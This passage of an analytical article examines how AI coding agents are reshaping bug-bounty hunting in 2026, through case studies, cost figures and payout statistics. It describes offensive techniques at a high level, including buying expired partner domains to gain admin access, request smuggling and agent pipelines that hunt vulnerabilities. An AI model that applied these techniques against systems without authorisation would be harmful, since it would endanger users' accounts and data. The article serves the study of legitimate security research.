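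In XBOW's press release, which Taiwan's Central News Agency carried in Chinese as *XBOW因發現影響十億使用者的漏洞而獲獎* (2026), de Moor said that attackers now move at this speed and defenders have to keep up. He credited the strongest models combined with human intelligence and long experience in security.

The economics had also changed. Dolan-Gavitt estimates that the model cost roughly $40,000 over the six days, about a sixth of the reward, excluding salaries and the earlier months. He calculated this from the logs of Codex, OpenAI's general coding tool, which suggests that other skilled researchers could attempt something similar without XBOW's own product. But an independent hunter would have to risk $40,000 before knowing whether the chain would work or whether Google already knew about one of the flaws.

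## Do skill, creativity and context still need a human hunter?

Few independent hunters can risk $40,000 on one attempt at Chrome, but some have built cheaper agents of their own. Their results are a better test of Sadeghipour's view than XBOW's, because he was talking about what AI does for individual hunters.

### Does an agent need an expert?

Pedro Paniago, a security consultant at PwC Belgium, hunts bugs on the side. He kept hearing both that AI could find only simple flaws and that it already outperformed people, so he tried it at a two-week bug bounty event in Belgium. The target was large and mature, and he had never tested it. He describes the trial in an undated interview, Cyber Security Coalition's *Bug bounty hunter on the reality of autonomous AI hacking*. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but the interview doesn't name which model it ran.

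Paniago first simply asked Claude Code to find vulnerabilities, and that failed. He then gave it the event's rules on what it could test, login details, open-source security tools and written instructions that turned his own way of working into steps it could follow. He chose to do no hacking by hand after that. The system found ways around logins and payments, as well as flaws in access control and business logic. He submitted 14 valid reports and finished first, ahead of some highly skilled hunters.

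Sadeghipour could fairly cite this as evidence for his view. The tool was useless until an expert told it how to work, and Paniago says it still overrates the severity of its findings and sometimes reports intended behaviour as a flaw. He estimates that AI can do about 80% of the execution, while people still have to validate findings, make strategic decisions and communicate.

But the trial also supports the view that AI will displace human hunters. Paniago had to write his method down only once, and anyone with a copy of the instructions can run them on any number of targets. People may therefore be able to use the system without his expertise, even if he needed it to build the system. Giving the same files to a beginner and comparing the results would test this. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from his method, since some of what he added, such as the login details,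 took no special skill.

Joseph Thacker, a bounty hunter who builds agents, argues both sides of this question. In his March 2026 essay *The Agentic Hacking Era*, he reports finding 15 vulnerabilities in six weeks with Claude Code, most of them high or critical. He doesn't think someone without experience could do the same, because he has seen hundreds or thousands of real and false bugs and can quickly dismiss a finding that Claude labels critical. However, he tells sceptics to ask Claude Code to write its own hacking instructions, point it at a target and watch. If a model can write a usable method, an expert's written method is worth less.

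AI can sometimes find a flaw with a very simple method. PentesterLab describes how Eddie Zhang tested several AI tools on an unpublished flaw in phpIPAM, a program for managing network addresses. An open-source hacking agent called Strix ran for almost 12 hours and used 60 million tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies usually charge, without finding it. A model running on local hardware found it every time, because simple software made it go through the code file by file. Thinking of that method takes little expertise, though hunters who test commercial websites rarely have access to the code.

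### Flaws that depend on context

Thacker also ran one of the best-documented agent projects of 2026 with a partner known as JD, a full-time cardiologist. In *we built a hackbot* (1 July 2026), they report 126 vulnerabilities in five months. They credit Anthropic's then-new Claude 4.6 models with turning their agents from assistants into independent bug finders.

After one night, the first version had used a quarter of their tokens and filled a dashboard with reports that were mostly nonsense. It tested a target for about 20 minutes, accepted the first plausible explanation for whatever it saw, and stopped. They made it turn each result into new tasks so it would keep testing, but then it spent hours on targets with almost nothing to attack. So they added a second agent to assess each target and tell the first agent to continue or move on, with messages like "there is definitely a bug here.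 find it!" when a target looked good.

About 80% of the findings were still false positives. Adding a third agent, whose only job was to disprove findings, reduced this to about 60%.

Thacker and JD also worked hard to keep the system logged in, as PentesterLab noted. Websites try to keep automated browsers out, so at one point the system used 80% of its tokens trying to log in. They solved this with one ordinary computer and a normal browser, which stayed logged in and passed its sessions to the agents. They say this improved the findings more than any smarter model or better instructions did.

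Of the 126 flaws, 49 were critical and 39 high. Companies had accepted or were still reviewing 77, had closed 35 as duplicates, and had rejected 14 as informative or not applicable. Thacker and JD therefore say 89% were confirmed as real, which is a little generous because it includes reports under review. The 89% also can't describe the agent's raw output if 60% of that output was false. Somebody presumably discarded most of the findings before submitting the rest, which takes the kind of judgement Sadeghipour thinks hunters need.

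Many of the flaws were access control flaws, like the invoice flaw in the invented shop. An agent with two accounts can often test for these without knowing much about the business. At the money-transfer company Western Union, the system found a service that gave customers' personal details to anyone who supplied a phone number.

Another find took more imagination. Google had a website for managing its business partners, and the pair noticed that about 170 of the partners' email domains had expired. They bought one, registered as if they worked for that partner, and became one of its administrators. Claude Code then found that one administrator could promote another to the highest rank on the site, with power over about 60,000 users. Thacker jokes that when he says "I" found it, he means Claude Code, JD and himself, so it's hard to tell who thought of buying the domain, which was the most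 creative step.

Business logic flaws should be harder for agents. In *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), Kara Sprague gave the examples of a refund process that somebody can abuse and an approval that somebody can skip. She said 72% of the researchers HackerOne surveyed named business logic flaws as their fastest-growing category. Hunters could be moving to work that AI can't do, but AI could equally be helping them find these flaws, since 85% said they were building their AI skills. But Paniago's system found some business logic flaws without any manual hacking, and Sprague wouldn't predict how long the human advantage will last.

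YesWeHack, another bounty platform, found a different weakness when it tried Claude Code on two practice websites. The write-up is undated, but the model was Opus 4.8, which suggests mid-2026. The tester didn't tell the model what type of flaw either site had. In the first test, the model spotted the code behind a cross-site scripting flaw within seconds and wrote an attack for it. It then failed to follow a redirect the attack needed, and repeated the same failing step for almost 20 minutes.

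The second flaw was request smuggling, in which two servers place the boundary between requests differently, which lets an attacker interfere with other people's traffic. The model had no access to the servers' code and tried other approaches before finding the right one. After 34 minutes it had identified the flaw and worked out how to exploit it. The tester did the last step by hand and captured another user's login session.

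YesWeHack concludes that Claude Code is "a teammate, not a replacement", because hunters get paid for proof. That fairly describes these two tests. But the model stalled because it missed a step in a procedure, and the guide's remedy is to write instructions telling it to check redirects and change its approach after repeated failures. This is a much smaller obstacle than failing to understand what a business intended. Two practice sites are also a very small sample, and YesWeHack, like HackerOne, needs customers to keep paying for human hunters.

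The best human teams can still beat the best AI-assisted teams in hacking contests, at least by some measures. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, August 2026) covers results from Hack The Box, which runs hacking challenges. Teams using AI solved challenges faster, but the top human team solved more. Bounty programmes reward whoever reports a flaw first, so the faster team might earn more.

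### Can AI help every hunter and still displace some?

Even if AI helps each hunter find more flaws, there may be work for fewer hunters. Suppose 100 hunters each find ten payable flaws a year, or 1,000 in total. AI then lets each of them find 30, while the number of payable flaws grows by half, to 1,500, because companies release more software. At 30 flaws each, 50 hunters are enough to find them all.

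The other 50 might not have to leave. If all 100 stay and share the flaws equally, each finds 15, which is more than before. But hunters compete for flaws, so 50 who adopt AI early could find nearly all of them. Bounties could also fall. If the average bounty halved, 15 flaws would earn as much as seven and a half used to, and the hunters would have to pay for their AI out of that.

Microsoft paid $17 million to 344 researchers in one year (Microsoft, 2025) and over $20 million to 562 in the next, which ended in June 2026 (Abdullahi, 2026, *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million*). Total payments rose by about 18% and the number of people paid by 63%, so the average per person fell from roughly $49,400 to $35,600. Established hunters didn't necessarily earn less, because newcomers with one small award each would also pull the average down. Microsoft had also widened its rules to reward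 research that its programmes previously excluded (ITPro, *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*).

The number of reports has grown much faster elsewhere. Wordfence, which protects WordPress websites, asks researchers whether they used AI. Its founder, Mark Maunder, writes in *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* that the share who did rose from 16% in late November 2025 to about 66% the following spring. The total number of reports had risen by 453% since October. Researchers report their own AI use, but Wordfence pays the same either way, so they have little reason to lie.

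If 16% of reports also used AI in October, reports made without it would have more than doubled by spring too. For every 100 reports in October, there would have been 553 by spring, and the number made without AI would have risen from 84 to about 188. These numbers therefore don't show AI users crowding out everybody else, though they also don't show how many of the reports made without AI were valid or earned a bounty. Maunder doesn't expect AI to replace human researchers in the near term.

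Luke Stephens, a hunter known as Hakluke, worries more about payouts. tl;dr sec's *Autonomous Vulnerability Hunting, GuardDog 3.0, Are Bug Bounties Cooked?*, a July 2026 newsletter, summarises his argument. Finding critical bugs used to take years of intuition and knowledge of a target, but now anybody with a subscription to a leading model has a chance. Supply has risen without a rise in demand, and payouts have fallen. Stephens still thinks bounties will survive, and advises hunters to use AI to look for types of flaw that nobody else has considered.

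HackerOne's totals seem to contradict him. Sprague wrote in Infosecurity Magazine that researchers earned more than $47 million through the platform in the first half of 2026, over 25% more than a year earlier. She argued that payouts would be falling if AI were pushing researchers aside. But total payouts can rise while the typical payment per flaw or per person falls, as the average did at Microsoft. Sprague acknowledged that easy findings now pay less and that the growth "isn't evenly shared".

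Some programmes have cut back. Google lowered its Chrome bounties and raised its Android ones in April 2026, citing AI for both changes, according to SecurityWeek's *Will AI Kill the Bug Bounty Industry?*. The curl project, which develops a data-transfer tool, had ended its HackerOne programme in January because, by one security executive's account, over 95% of submissions were AI-generated junk. In March HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws in open-source software, because they were finding flaws faster than maintainers could fix them. HackerOne (2026) reports that its customers' backlog of valid, unresolved reports grew by 131% in two years, even though those customers were fixing flaws faster.

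In July 2026, three researchers at the security company Hacktron took over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, which gave them access to OpenAI's internal code. In *Hacking OpenAI*, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026) explain that they suspected OpenAI's public forum could be a way in because people signed in to it with their OpenAI accounts. They noticed that the forum handled one type of image unusually and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to inspect the software that read those images, and it found that some security fixes were missing. The attack took less than 72 hours, and OpenAI paid only $6,500.

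OpenAI said the award covered only the fault on its own side, because its rules excluded testing of the forum, which another company hosted. The award is therefore weak evidence that the price of a serious flaw has collapsed. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported in November that OpenAI had since raised its top bounty to that amount for exceptional critical findings. The case is better evidence of the division of labour Sadeghipour describes, because the researchers chose the route and the model found the weak point.

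Hunters' bounties also have to cover what they spend on AI. Stephens estimates that top hunters spend hundreds to thousands of dollars a month on tokens. Mohan Pedhapati, one of the three Hacktron researchers, had earlier spent $2,283 and a week of back and forth with Claude on an attack against an outdated copy of Chrome inside the chat app Discord, according to Security Affairs' *AI Model Claude Opus turns bugs into exploits for just $2,283*. Thacker and JD say a skilled hacker can now spend hundreds on tokens to earn thousands, but they don't publish their accounts. Their largest bounty was $15,000. Aaron Sant Miller of the consultancy Booz Allen told SecurityWeek that AI companies may be charging less than their models cost to run. If so, hunters' costs could rise.

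Thacker had predicted much of this. In *This is How They Tell Me Bug Bounty Ends*, an essay written before his 2026 posts, he expected a "slow handoff" that would speed up once an agent cost less to run than it earned. At that point, people would run as many agents as they could. He thought hunters outside the top 10% would be fine, but some of the futures he imagined for them were in streaming or fitness, so his optimism is compatible with most of them no longer hunting.

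By February 2026, Thacker had a more specific prediction. In *AI's Impact on Software and Bug Bounty*, he predicted that reports would double that year, then decline over the next year or two as companies ran agents on their own software, which would make it "much tougher to thrive". Wordfence's volume had more than doubled by then or soon afterwards. It is too early to judge the predicted decline, which matters more to hunters' income than the rise.

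### Do hunters with the same models miss the same flaws?

Sprague mainly replies that AI makes variety more valuable. People who rely on the same few models inherit the same blind spots, she wrote, which capable attackers look for. Running one model a hundred times gives "variations of one kind", while thousands of independent researchers bring different ideas.

Some evidence suggests that agents converge on the same flaws. Cassim Khouani, a French hunter known as Aituglo, said he left Claude working overnight and woke up to ten bugs, half of them duplicates. More than a quarter of Thacker and JD's findings were duplicates. A software maintainer who handles 20 to 40 reports a week writes in Adventures in Nodeland's *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026) that almost all are now AI-written, and that three to five duplicates are usual. But hunters submitted plenty of duplicates before AI, and finding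 the same flaws doesn't prove that agents miss the same ones.

Like her colleague Prins, Sprague has a commercial reason to say that customers need a crowd, but her argument also raises a problem for HackerOne. If most of its hunters use the same models, the crowd is less varied than its size suggests. YesWeHack found that 91% of hunters use AI tools. Variety can also come from different methods without different people. In the phpIPAM experiment, changing how the software read the code exposed a flaw that Strix had missed. Sprague is probably right that an unusual idea is worth more when everybody else has the same assistant, but that helps only hunters who have unusual ideas.

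### What this means for beginners

Beginners gain the most from AI at first. Thacker wrote in March 2026 that they could probably make money "for the next couple months", since tokens were cheap on a subscription and even minor flaws paid something. He expected easy flaws to become scarcer as more people used agents. Dave Gerry is more hopeful, though as chief executive of Bugcrowd, which needs new hunters, he has a reason to sound encouraging. He told IT Brew that under-18s are one of the fastest-growing groups of hunters, and that young people already understand prompt injection and how to build software around a model.

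Beginners who use AI may be learning less. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers six years of results from Carnegie Mellon University's hacking competitions for students. Newcomers in 2026 were better prepared than any earlier group, and the median time to a first solution of a hard challenge was five minutes. But once AI tools were common, returning students improved only about half as fast as in earlier years, even after the researchers adjusted for how long each had used the platform. Better starting scores leave less room to improve, so AI may not explain the whole gap. Still, the results support Sadeghipour's rule that beginners should learn a skill before using AI to speed it up.

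Following his rule takes time, though, and agents most easily find the minor flaws that beginners used to earn money reporting while they learned. Stephens fears that if hunters have to spend hundreds of dollars a month to compete, bounties will stop being a way into the profession for talented people around the world.

In 2026 HackerOne also began giving priority in triage to researchers with a record of valid, original reports, so newcomers wait longer. Sprague says this keeps good findings from getting stuck behind a hundred automated guesses, but that a talented newcomer must be able to move up quickly. A beginner who reports a flaw first should still count as the first, but she waits longer to be paid and to find out whether she was right.
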